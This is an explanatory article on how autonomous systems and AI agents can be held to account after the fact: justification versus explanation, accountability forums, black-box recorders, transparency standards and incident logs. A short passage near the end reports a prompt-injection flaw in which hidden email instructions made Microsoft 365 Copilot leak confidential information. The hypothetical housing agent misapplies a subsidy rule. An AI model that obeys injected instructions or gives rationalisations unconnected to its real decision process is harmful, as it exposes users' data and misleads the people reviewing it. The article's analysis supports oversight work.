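# After-the-fact justification of autonomous systems: records, outside investigators and public authorities

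## What does it mean to justify an autonomous system's decision after the fact?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars and the software some public offices use to decide benefit claims. A newer kind is the AI agent, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools that let it send messages, change files or make payments. When an autonomous system does something that matters to somebody, people usually ask why it did that and whether it should have. Justifying the decision after the fact means showing, once the system has acted, that its action was acceptable under a stated norm, such as a law, a mandate or a safety rule.

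The people who ask for a justification often had no part in building or running the system. They may be tenants who have lost a payment, judges, or accident investigators who arrive a week after the accident. Scholars of law and public administration worked out what such questioning involves well before anyone applied it to software, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### A cancelled housing subsidy

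Suppose that a city housing office pays rent subsidies and uses an AI agent to review its case files. The office has given the agent one objective (its "assigned goal"), which is to reduce overpayments. Under the city's rule, the office ends a subsidy when a household's income exceeds 2,100 in each of three months. One tenant earned 2,150, then 2,240, then 1,980. The agent averaged the three figures, got 2,123, and cancelled the subsidy because the average was above 2,100.

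An explanation is a statement of what caused a decision. In this case, the agent cancelled the subsidy because the average was above the limit. That explanation is true, and an outsider with access to the agent could check it by changing the third figure to 1,900. The average would drop to 2,097, and the same calculation would not lead the agent to cancel the subsidy.

To justify a decision is to show that it was acceptable under a stated norm. This decision can't be justified, because the rule requires all three months to be above 2,100 and the third was 1,980. The tenant should have kept the money. More detail about how the agent computes averages would not justify the decision.

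Now suppose the tenant complains, and the office writes back that the third payslip arrived after the deadline, which is also a ground for ending a subsidy. The payslip may have arrived late, but the agent never looked at the date. The office has offered a rationalisation, a plausible reason supplied afterwards that did not produce the decision. Rationalisations are hard to catch because, as in this letter, every statement may be true. To expose this one, the tenant would need evidence of what the agent did with the file.

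*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Malgieri, distinguishes explanation from justification in much the same way. On this view, an explanation gives the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification includes that explanation and adds why the decision was right and just. That seems correct for most purposes, but a decision can be right even when the factors that led to it do not justify it. If the third month's income were 2,130, the rule itself would require cancellation. The agent, still averaging, would reach the right result for the wrong reason. Whether the office may then defend the result with a reason that the agent never used is a separate dispute with a long history in the courts.

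The same paper quotes a remark by the legal theorist Schauer that helps locate the fault. Someone who gives a reason for a decision normally gives a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. "The average was above the limit" is a reason of this kind. Anyone who gives it is committed to cancelling every subsidy where the average is above the limit, a policy the city never adopted.

### The account-giver and the forum

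Accountability is an arrangement under which somebody must answer for what was done. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens compared the popular term to a dustbin filled with good intentions, and narrowed it to a relation between two parties. An account-giver must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a court, a minister, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the account-giver may face consequences.

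Bovens included consequences in the definition because, if nothing can follow from a bad answer, the account-giver is merely passing on information. The consequences have to be possible, even if the forum never imposes them. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to formally punish anyone. He also left transparency out of the definition. If the housing office published the agent's source code, tenants could read it, but no particular body would be examining the office's conduct.

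*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) divides the relation into three phases, taken from the public-administration scholar Schillemans. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct. The housing office would give a tribunal the income figures, the text of the rule and whatever record it has of the agent's calculation. In the debating phase, the forum examines the account and asks for more, and the account-giver answers and defends itself. The tribunal might ask why the agent averaged the income figures. The office might reply that averaging smooths out irregular pay, and the tribunal would then ask where the rule permits that. In the judgement phase, the forum reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow.

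Cranefield and Oren borrow a list of four remedies from work on public services, only one of which is punishment: putting the error right, penalising those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. The tenant mostly wants the subsidy back. But an agent that averages one household's income presumably averages everyone's. Guaranteeing against recurrence would mean correcting the calculation and reopening the other files, which may matter far more than the single repayment.

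In the judgement phase, the forum assesses both the conduct and the reasons given for it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists applying standards to both among the tasks of accountability. An office can fail on either. If the third month's figure were 2,130, the cancellation would pass but the averaging would not.

A justification has to show the forum that a decision was acceptable, but not that it was the best one available. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25. The passenger has no complaint, even if there was a faster route. Similarly, an engineer who proves that a system had a better option has not yet shown that its decision was unacceptable.

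Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, ask what has to be in place before any of this can work. They treat accountability as answerability and name three conditions for it:

- **Authority recognition.** Somebody delegates a task, and whoever takes it on accepts that a forum will judge how they carried it out. Without that acceptance, reporting is a favour.
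- **Interrogation.** The account-giver is open to scrutiny from outside. A body that answers only to itself is not accountable at all.
- **Limitation of power.** The forum can monitor and evaluate performance, and this restrains what the account-giver does with the powers it has received.

A developer that investigates its own AI agent and publishes a frank report may provide very good information, but the interrogation condition remains unmet until an outsider can question the report. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, make a related distinction between information that an operator pushes out and information that a questioner can pull. The debating phase depends on the forum being able to pull information, because an operator may choose too narrowly what to push.

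### Who gives the account

Several parties might supply the reasons for a system's decision. The operator (here the housing office) knows the mandate and why it put the agent to work, but may not know why the software took an average. The developer knows the design but may never have read the subsidy rule. A third party, meaning an investigator, auditor or evaluator who neither built nor operates the system, can reconstruct the explanation and test it against the rule. But third parties owe the tenant nothing, and their findings are evidence for the forum to consider alongside the account that the office must still give.

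The remaining candidate is the system. Cranefield and Oren argue that software agents should participate in accountability by giving accounts and even demanding them, and they illustrate the idea with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot reaches the wounded hours late. The human operator asks why it did not take the direct route, and it answers that a rescue robot was in the way. The operator accepts this because the rescue robot was on a high-priority mission. The supply robot had then met an obstacle that was not on any map. It had not requested a special mapping flight because its norms allowed one only if the mission's priority was above 5 and the latest map was at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old. The operator cuts the map-age threshold for earthquakes to one hour.

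The story illustrates the debating phase well, since each "why" uncovers a fact that the previous answer left out. The robot followed its norm, and the norm turned out to be bad. But the robots' answers are true because Cranefield and Oren wrote them that way, whereas with language models, the match between the reasons a model states and the causes of its behaviour is an open problem. The questions also extend beyond the robots, and the last account in the story comes from a person. Some days later, several mapping drones fail because the operator had postponed their maintenance to get more flights out of them, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator should have consulted a technician first.

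Existing law works the same way, mostly because a judgement has to fall on someone who can comply with it or bear the penalty. A court can order a housing office to repay a tenant, and a regulator can fine a company, but neither can do anything comparable to a program that has no money and no post to lose. Novelli and colleagues allow account-givers to be groups or legal persons, which includes companies. In their example, a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and the bank, with its system, must answer to the customer. The IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidance produced under a large professional body for engineers and first published in 2019, takes a similar position. It places autonomous systems under property law, as things that somebody owns, and calls for registers in which people can always find out who is legally responsible for a given system.

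Williams and colleagues cite a list of barriers to accountability that the philosopher Nissenbaum drew up in 1996 and that still applies: so many people contribute to a system that blame is spread thin, people accept software faults as inevitable, they use the computer as a scapegoat, and software producers disclaim responsibility. If "the agent decided" counted as a complete answer, any office with an agent could use it as a scapegoat. The opposite mistake is to blame one person in an automated system when the whole system malfunctions. Elish, whom Williams and colleagues also cite, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for that person. In the housing office, this would be the clerk whose name is printed on the cancellation letter.

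### The decision and the goal behind it

The tribunal can restore the subsidy and order the office to correct the formula. That settles the decision, but not whether the office should have told an agent to reduce overpayments.

If each of three monthly incomes is above 2,100, their average is too, so an agent that averages will never keep paying a household that the rule cuts off. But two high months can raise the average above 2,100 even when the third is below it, so all of the agent's errors cancel subsidies that tenants should have kept. An office that measured only overpayments would find no errors.

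Justifying the decision means comparing it with the subsidy rule, while justifying the goal means defending people's choice to count money wrongly paid out and ignore money wrongly withheld. The second defense relies on different norms, perhaps the purpose of the subsidy or a duty of fair treatment, and often takes place in a different forum. A tribunal that hears one tenant's appeal may have no power to review the office's objectives, but a city council or an audit office might. The agent cannot help much with defending the goal, because if asked why it cancels so readily, it could at best cite the goal that somebody else chose for it.

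The separation also works in the other direction. In the earthquake story, nobody would object to the goal of delivering supplies, and the robot's choice was correct under its norms. The wounded still waited because the map rule, which came between the goal and the choice, had failed.

*Ethically Aligned Design* recommends that creators and operators register certain high-level facts about a system, including its intended use and its "optimization goals, loss functions, and reward functions". Loss and reward functions are numerical scores that training lowers or raises, so they are the nearest thing to a written record of what the builders asked for. An investigator who had both entries could compare the system's stated purpose with the objective the builders encoded. The register would not establish what goal the system ended up pursuing, which an investigator would still have to infer from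 behaviour and records.

### From a rationale to justified agency

Engineers have wanted programs to explain their decisions for decades. By the 1980s, some reasoning programs kept their chains of inference and displayed them when a user asked how they had reached a conclusion. Later, researchers built simulated military agents that recorded their decisions and answered questions about what they would have done under different circumstances. *Ethically Aligned Design*, a nonbinding guidance document, made such explanation a general principle. Its sixth principle calls for people to create and operate systems "to provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made", though the word "all" appears only in the summary and not in the chapter itself.

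"Rationale" can mean either an explanation or a justification. The housing agent's rationale is unambiguous, since it cancelled the subsidy because the average was above the limit. That rationale would satisfy the principle as written and still leave the tenant without a subsidy that the rule allowed. The neighbouring principle on transparency, which says that the basis of a decision should always be discoverable, is more clearly about causes. One of its examples is a button that makes a care robot explain the action it has just taken.

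Langley (2019) distinguishes three kinds of agency in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. His example is a man driving a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and at one point drives on the pavement, but avoids collisions. Afterwards he says that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that this mattered more than the traffic laws. Langley wants machines that can justify themselves as the driver does, by admitting that they broke some norms and citing a more important one.

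By these definitions, the housing agent has the first ability but lacks the second. Langley hypothesized that a system with both would need nothing else to justify itself, since its builders could encode norms in much the same way as goals. He called this an empirical claim and proposed testing it by adding the two abilities to an agent separately, then combining them to see whether the agent produced acceptable justifications. The paper reports no such experiment. Even if the hypothesis is right, justified agency is an ability to offer justifications, and a forum can still reject them. For example, a judge might accept the justification for the red lights but reject the one for the pavement.

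Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built something close to what Langley described. Their agent has explicit rules written in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or eventually happen, and it acts to satisfy them as far as it can. A user can ask which rules it has and how far it broke them. When the user asks why it acted as it did, the agent compares its actions with alternatives under the same rules and puts the result into English. The researchers had people rate the answers for intelligibility and perceived trust, among other things. Those ratings measure how the answers come across. The reason to believe the answers is that the agent is built to cite the same rules it uses to choose its actions.

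That guarantee does not extend to systems that learned their behaviour from data. Langley argued that plausible reasons made up afterwards were not acceptable, and that "opaque policies induced from large training sets will not suffice". Agents built on language models are such policies, so by his standard much of what organisations now deploy could not justify its decisions.

Data-protection authorities have asked the organisation to provide the justification. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that explaining an algorithm shows how it arrived at a decision but not why anyone took that decision. It credits Berlin's data protection authority with being the first to require a justification where automatic processing is involved. It also cites guidelines, endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, that list what a justification should contain: the categories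 of data and why they are pertinent; how the organisation built any profile of the person, including any statistics used in the analysis; why that profile is relevant; and how it is used in the decision. The housing office could provide most of this without inspecting the language model's internals. It would have to disclose the average and explain why an average is relevant to a rule about each month.

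## Can reasons given afterwards justify a decision?

The main objection to reasons given afterwards is that somebody who already knows the outcome can find a principle to fit it. For example, a clinic might have one course of a flu treatment and three patients who need it. Ana is the sickest, Ben is the poorest and Carla has waited longest. Whichever patient the clinic's software picks, the clinic can send the other two a letter with a reasonable justification, because sensible people defend each of these grounds for priority. The letter gives them no evidence that the choice was a good one, because the clinic could have justified any of the three choices in the same way.

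The objection applies only when someone is free to choose a principle after seeing the result. If the clinic had already adopted a protocol of treating the sickest first, and Ana's readings were the worst, it hardly matters that nobody explained this to Ben until a week later. The dispute is therefore over what must be fixed in advance, and whether a justification must also report what actually caused the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that it need not.

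### The argument for justifying without explaining

Babic and colleagues start by criticising software that generates explanations. They call the output of one leading program, LIME, a rationalisation. LIME takes a single decision by a complex model, such as refusing a loan to an applicant called Steve, and builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer for Steve. It then reports what the simple model implies, for instance that Steve would have got the loan if his income had been a certain amount higher. But the simple model is only a linear approximation of the complex one. It may fit well for applicants similar to Steve and badly for others, so another applicant would get a linear model with different weights.

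That seems a little harsh. If raising Steve's income would change the complex model's output, he has learned something true about why he was refused. He still has not learned whether income should count for that much, which is the question the rest of the argument addresses.

People can trust something without fully understanding it. Researchers still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. Understanding something can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program that manages a queue for donated organs. It is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car.

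An American appeals court generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. It does not ask whether the judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, was really motivated by sympathy for the police.

The philosophical distinction between motivating and normative reasons applies to this practice. A motivating reason moves someone to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This reason explains his donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

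Suppose an automated system has placed Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Babic and colleagues say that motivating reasons are out of reach with a complex model, so a program cannot give Tom the explanation it is meant to provide. Normative reasons are still available. People can compare Tom with the other patients on need, the transplant's chance of success and life expectancy. They can also insist that his race must never count, whatever the consequences. These reasons are not meant to describe what happened inside the model, so they are just as good when given after the decision. The paper concludes that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

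### Where the argument is weakest

Babic and colleagues are right that an explanation is not enough, but they are wrong to infer that it is not needed. Some norms restrict how a decision may be made, such as "Tom's race must never count." Two hospitals could produce identical queues, one using race and the other ignoring it, and nobody could tell from the lists which was which. To show that it kept the rule, a hospital needs evidence about what influenced the result. It might rerun the model with the patients' race changed, along with details such as postcode that can stand in for race. Babic and colleagues could accept this test without giving up much, since it does not require anyone to examine the model's inner workings, but it still provides evidence about causes.

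The red sports car example is meant to show that understanding a program does not guarantee trust in it, and it does. It also shows someone discovering a serious defect by learning how the program works. A patient with a red car might receive a good letter about medical need and survival rates, and a reviewer who saw only the letter would approve it.

The paper also concedes in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court, but it treats bribery as an extreme exception to the rule that courts ignore a judge's real motives. But the bribe matters because the law forbids certain ways of reaching a judgment, even one that another judge might have reached honestly. Rules against discrimination also forbid certain ways of reaching a decision, and they are common in lending, hiring and medicine.

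Babic and colleagues discuss an imaginary queue of 100 patients. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are White, in their fifties and in poor health. The system gives the first fifty places to the White patients. Babic and colleagues find this hard to justify, but allow that one could try if a random draw had set the order. They reasonably take no position on whether the process or the outcome should decide the matter, because they suspect that it depends on the context. But if a fair draw can justify the queue, whether the queue is acceptable depends on how it was produced, so Tom needs to know whether there was a draw. He would have reason to doubt a claim that there was, because a random ordering would put all fifty White patients first only about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts. The hospital would need very good records to be believed.

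The paper also describes decision-makers who start by treating the sickest flu patients, notice that most of the people they turn away are Black, and switch to treating the poorest. The two groups of treated patients look racially balanced when combined. Babic and colleagues say that the decision-makers ought to disclose the switch and explain it. Someone who saw only the final totals wouldn't know about the switch. Babic and colleagues also accept that people can give false justifications, but answer that a demand for reasons at least forces decision-makers to commit to something that others can scrutinise. This is true, but the scrutiny won't achieve much unless there is something to check the reasons against.

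The comparison with appeals courts works because those courts have a lot to check a decision against. The trial judge applied existing law and gave reasons in a written opinion, the factual record is fixed, and the appeals court can reverse the decision. Without any of that, the court would be in Ben's position, reading a letter from the clinic. Babic and colleagues acknowledge part of the difference when they note that an appeal is a second look at an original justification, whereas a person facing an automated decision may be asking for a justification for the first time.

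Much of their argument holds. Some norms concern only the result, such as a subsidy rule that depends only on three months of income. In such cases, a reason the software never used can justify a particular result, even if someone thinks of it a year later. It can't justify keeping the software in use, because a faulty method that happened to get one case right will get others wrong. This is why the word "reliable" matters so much in their conclusion. Similarly, trust in paracetamol rests on trials with many patients, which a letter about a single patient couldn't replace.

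### Publishing the design

One remedy for the freedom to pick a principle afterwards is to publish the principle first. Babic and colleagues mention an approach of this kind, design publicity, by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò. The organisation publishes enough about how it designed and tested a system for outsiders to debate whether the system's decisions are justified.

Explanations of single cases leave too much unexamined. Telling an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan doesn't show that income is a proper ground for lending. Such explanations also don't reveal patterns across cases. A lender's use of postcodes may disadvantage one racial group, but race will appear in none of its explanations because it was never an input.

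Under design publicity, the organisation states the system's goal and why it is worth pursuing. It then shows how it turned the goal into something measurable, since a program cannot calculate "safety" or "fairness" directly. Finally, it publishes its tests and their results.

For example, a stadium's owners might want face recognition at the gates to keep out terrorists. The vendor trains the system to get the highest possible share of classifications right, which treats letting in one terrorist as no worse than turning away one innocent fan. Once the vendor has published this choice, a security expert can object to it. The vendor has also defined fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups. Others may dispute that definition, or ask whether the people who built the database of terrorists' faces were biased. Design publicity requires the organisation to publish enough for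 people to have these arguments, but not to win them.

The organisation must also prove that it applies the same system to everyone. Suppose a hospital allocates a scarce life-saving resource by lottery, until the person in charge recognises the head physician's son and gives it to him. The published design would look as fair as before. Retraining can cause a less serious version of the same problem, because two people with identical files may get different answers in different months. Organisations should therefore announce and justify such changes to the system.

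When a system's design is sound and its operator applies it consistently, defenders can use the political philosopher John Rawls's argument that outcomes are just if they result from just institutions applied impartially. A lender can use this argument to defend mistakenly refusing some people who would have repaid, because the information needed to identify them may not exist or may have been impossible to collect without invading their privacy.

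Design publicity answers the objection about Ana, Ben and Carla better than anything in *Justifiability and AI*, because the clinic can't quietly replace a published goal after seeing who got the treatment. It does less for individuals, since a low overall error rate doesn't justify a decision to someone whose file contained a wrong number. Consistency is also a weak requirement, which an employer could meet by rejecting every applicant from certain streets. The approach suits systems that repeatedly make one kind of decision. An AI agent with a broad assignment may do something its developer never tested, and the published goal could be too general to settle whether that act was acceptable.

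### Contesting the decision

Babic and colleagues also list work by Henin and Le Métayer as an attempt to put justification into practice. Henin and Le Métayer, too, separate explanation from justification. They add that the norm behind a justification is independent of the system and usually comes from the law or from the organisation that uses the system. In their view, people hold someone responsible for a decision that falls short of such a norm by contesting it.

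This gives the person affected something specific to dispute. Ben could say that the clinic misread his lung capacity, that its protocol was never meant for patients with his condition, or that treating the sickest first is a bad policy. The clinic should correct his file if he is right about the reading, reopen similar cases if he is right about the protocol, and change the policy if he is right that it is bad. He needs the protocol and his own readings to make these arguments, but he doesn't need to know how the software works internally.

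In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosophers Habermas and Perelman to describe justifications as reasons meant to make a decision acceptable. This definition leaves a problem, because people can accept a justification that doesn't deserve it. Babic and colleagues also worry that justifications may serve mainly to placate people.

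The worry bears directly on a proposal by Kolářová and Schmude (2026). In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, they argue that organisations should tell people subject to a system's decisions which norms and values guide it. They give three reasons. First, people need this information because they tend to see a decision system as carrying the intentions of the institution behind it, so they ask why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. Second, justifications affect whether people accept or contest a decision, and help those who contest it choose a suitable channel. Third, having to state its norms encourages an organisation to think about accountability from design through to use.

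This position paper supports its claims with other people's research. The most concrete evidence comes from a 2019 project in which Lee and colleagues worked with the people affected to design a system for distributing donated food. Participants could choose how much weight to give food access, income and travel time. Taking part made people more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation somewhere else. But they had helped to set the priorities, which is a much bigger concession to them than a letter about priorities somebody else had set. The claim about encouraging accountability is plausible, but the paper supports it only with arguments and doesn't compare organisations that state their norms with those that don't.

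Kolářová and Schmude illustrate their proposal with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. They drafted two information sheets. One gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the system's development. They say another sheet could describe whether the agency met those principles in practice. A jobseeker would need that sheet most, since an agency could publish admirable principles and ignore them.

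They argue that institutions should be responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate, so that jobseekers don't have to police the system alone, and that individuals should have an easy way to trigger a review. If an organisation says that its software ignores race but a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to require an investigation.

### Reasons before or during the act

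One way to avoid made-up reasons would be to have systems state their reasons earlier. Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, found some support for this in a study of autonomous systems for the home. They ran two workshops of about 75 minutes each, with 32 volunteers in total, 20 of them university staff who came for a free lunch and 12 of them attendees at the 2016 Mozilla Festival, a technology event. The volunteers watched slides instead of using a working system. The slides showed a man called Donald, whose house controls his heating, shopping, energy use and lifestyle, first in a version where everything goes well and then in one where it goes badly. In the bad version, the house sends his old car away for recycling and replaces it with an electric one without asking him.

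The participants showed little interest in how the house worked, and one pointed out that people already live with gas boilers they don't understand. The participants wanted to know what the house was doing, why, and on whose behalf. When they discussed Donald's car, one asked whether the motive might be to sell cars. This fits the view that people care more about purposes than mechanisms. However, purposes here include the real commercial motive, which a purely normative justification could leave out.

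Nilsson and colleagues conclude that a system should give its motives and reasons before or during the act, not afterwards. The evidence for that timing is weak. They rely on a participant's remark that "You would not like that kind of autonomy", but she was talking about a company forcing its newest product on customers who were attached to the old one. She may have wanted advance notice, or for the company to leave her things alone.

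A study this small can show that a concern exists and how people express it, but not how common it is, and these volunteers probably knew more about technology than most householders. Nilsson and colleagues reply that the expectations they found are common knowledge among competent adults, but this assumes what a larger sample would test. They also didn't compare early reasons with late ones, so they have no evidence that people trust early reasons more or that early reasons are more accurate. They admit that constant announcements would become a nuisance.

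Still, there is a good argument for early reasons that does not depend on the workshops. If a house announces "I am replacing the car to cut emissions" before doing so, its stated reason is fixed before anyone knows how things will turn out, and Donald can still say no. The announcement might be false, but an investigator can compare it with what happened next. That comparison isn't possible with a reason first given in reply to a complaint.

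### What a sound late justification needs

Some reasons have to be given after a decision, because nobody can foresee every question it will raise. Whether those reasons justify the decision or only rationalise it depends on how much freedom whoever gives them had in composing them. Three conditions remove most of that freedom.

The norm has to exist before the decision. If the clinic adopted "sickest first" on Monday, it can't defend Thursday's choice by appealing to poverty. The norm doesn't have to be written for the exact situation. Langley's driver, on the way to hospital with his friend, could appeal to a priority most people already accept. Organisations may also change their norms when they learn something, as the clinic should if its test for sickness keeps missing Black patients. The new norm applies to later decisions, and the clinic must defend the earlier ones under the old norm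 or admit they were wrong.

The evidence has to come from the time of the decision. For the clinic, this means the readings the software received and the version that was running. When the norm also restricts how the decision is made, as a ban on using race does, the evidence has to cover what influenced the choice. A later test can supply some of this if the clinic kept the same version of the software. Without such evidence, the clinic could keep "sickest first" as its norm and change its account of who was sickest.

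Finally, a forum has to be able to reject the account. For the clinic, this could be a review board that sees the protocol and the readings, hears Ben's side and can find against the clinic. This condition also supports the other two, because somebody has to notice when a norm is suspiciously new or a reading is missing.

These conditions apply to the decision, not the policy behind it. A clinic whose protocol put the richest patients first could meet all three, but it would still have to defend the protocol separately.

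## What must be recorded so that outsiders can reconstruct a decision?

A clinic that wants to defend last Thursday's choice of patient needs the readings its software received that day, which it will have only if something saved them at the time. Aviation faced the same problem, and *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) traces the history of the flight data recorder, the "black box" that investigators recover after a crash. It arrived on larger aircraft in 1958 and at first stored little more than navigation data and control movements. Recorders on modern aircraft store more than 1,000 different measurements.

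### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state. The word "ethical" refers to the people who deploy the robot, because Winfield and colleagues think putting a robot among people without a recorder would be irresponsible.

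*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claimed that if a recorder stored each step of a robot's ethical reasoning before an accident, an investigator could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That is realistic for a robot that follows written rules, since each step corresponds to a rule that somebody can read. A recorder can also store the internal numbers of a robot that learned its behaviour from data, but an investigator can't simply read them to find the reason for a decision.

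The 2022 draft standard covers social robots, which interact directly with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person to contact. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest describe the robot's operation and can include motor commands and the positions the motors reached, touch and distance readings, sound clips, camera images, the user's commands and the robot's replies.

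An operational record can also contain a code for the robot's decision and a reason for it. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and logs code 0020 with the words "obstacle detected". Six of its eight infrared sensors read 0.05 at that moment, and the other two, which are next to each other, read 0.23 and 0.15. An investigator could therefore check the reason against the readings in the same record. However, the draft makes both the decision and the readings optional, and requires only the record's size, the times and a checksum. Manufacturers and operators also choose what their decision codes mean, so the investigator would need their list of codes.

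By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image perhaps every ten, and the user's commands as they occur. A robot moving at walking pace covers nearly three metres in two seconds, so it could hit somebody between readings. When storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records. A recorder with room for 400 records, filling one every two seconds, would hold about 13 minutes. After an accident, somebody would have to switch the robot off or copy the data within that time.

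A checksum is a short number calculated from a record's contents. It reveals accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes, because whoever alters the record can calculate a matching checksum. Winfield wrote in *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022) that the draft was incomplete and covered only the data and its format. By then, his group had tried out recorders on two small robots.

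### Grading records for investigators

Most people who meet a robot could not use its data log. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, therefore grades a system separately for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*, and the final version is IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* uses driverless cars to illustrate the need for the standard. The cars it discusses carried only simple event recorders, from which investigators could learn what had gone wrong but not why.

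Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. For users, level 1 is a manual and level 3 is a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" For the public, level 1 requires a robot to identify itself as a machine. Certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system, while lawyers may want the maker's ethical risk assessment. The draft's levels for accident investigators, in an abbreviated version for robots, build on one another:

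| Level | What the investigator has to work with |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help to visualise the log |

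A level 3 log would show that the housing agent cancelled the subsidy, and a level 4 log would also show that it did so because the average income was above 2,100. Winfield and colleagues describe an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner that stops at level 3 because it has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. That seems sensible, since an engineer could probably use its readings and code to work out why it turned. An engineer can't do that with a system that learned its behaviour, so the logged reasons matter more. They are also harder to obtain, and somebody has to check whether they are true.

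A maker can comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling such a system compliant would be misleading, and want makers to publish the level for every group. An accident investigator could then see that a robot with an excellent manual had no data log.

### What investigators need from an AI agent

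An AI agent might read a web page, query another company's database and send an email as part of a single task, using a model that its developer updated the night before. Investigators may need records from all of these sources, whereas a robot's black box records only one machine in one place.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with the possible causes of an incident and works back to the records that would reveal them. The developers may have trained or built the system badly. Something in its surroundings may have triggered the failure, such as malicious text in an email. The agent may have mishandled the task, for example by overlooking an important input. Investigators need three classes of information to tell these causes apart.

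Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the agent, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, the documents the agent read and the actions it took. They also include the chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. Ezell and colleagues want separate logs for each component, including the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools, because a fault in that code can look like a fault in the model. System documentation and access cover how the developers built and changed the system, and whether investigators can run it again. Tool information covers what the agent's tools could do and what happened when it used them.

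Some of this information is too sensitive to put in every incident report. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what a report should include by default from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask:

| Class | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
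| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact version, and settings that are not sensitive | Training and evaluation details, a log of changes, and secure access to the system where the incident is serious enough |
| Tool information | The tool and its version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it requires | The agent's requests, the tool's responses and errors, the credentials used, and the tool's state before, during and after |

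For the cancelled subsidy, the activity log would show the three incomes and the average. The change log might show that the agent began averaging after an update, and the office would then know which other files to reopen. The tool records would show whether the income database had returned the right figures.

Public accounts of an incident can leave out details needed to explain it, as happened with a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public sources that Copilot's filters had not stopped the attack, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures might need different fixes,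 and outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's was adequate without the logs.

To rerun the agent with one input changed, investigators need the same version of the model and the same settings, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the randomness in the model's output. If the developer has kept only the newest version, the test will show how that version handles the tenant's file, which may differ from how the old one handled it.

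Scientists, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety. The guidance on agents that followed includes a principle of auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards. Under the guidance, developers should log inputs, tool use and outcomes. They should also log how the agent broke its goal into smaller ones, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, none of which an ordinary software log would contain.

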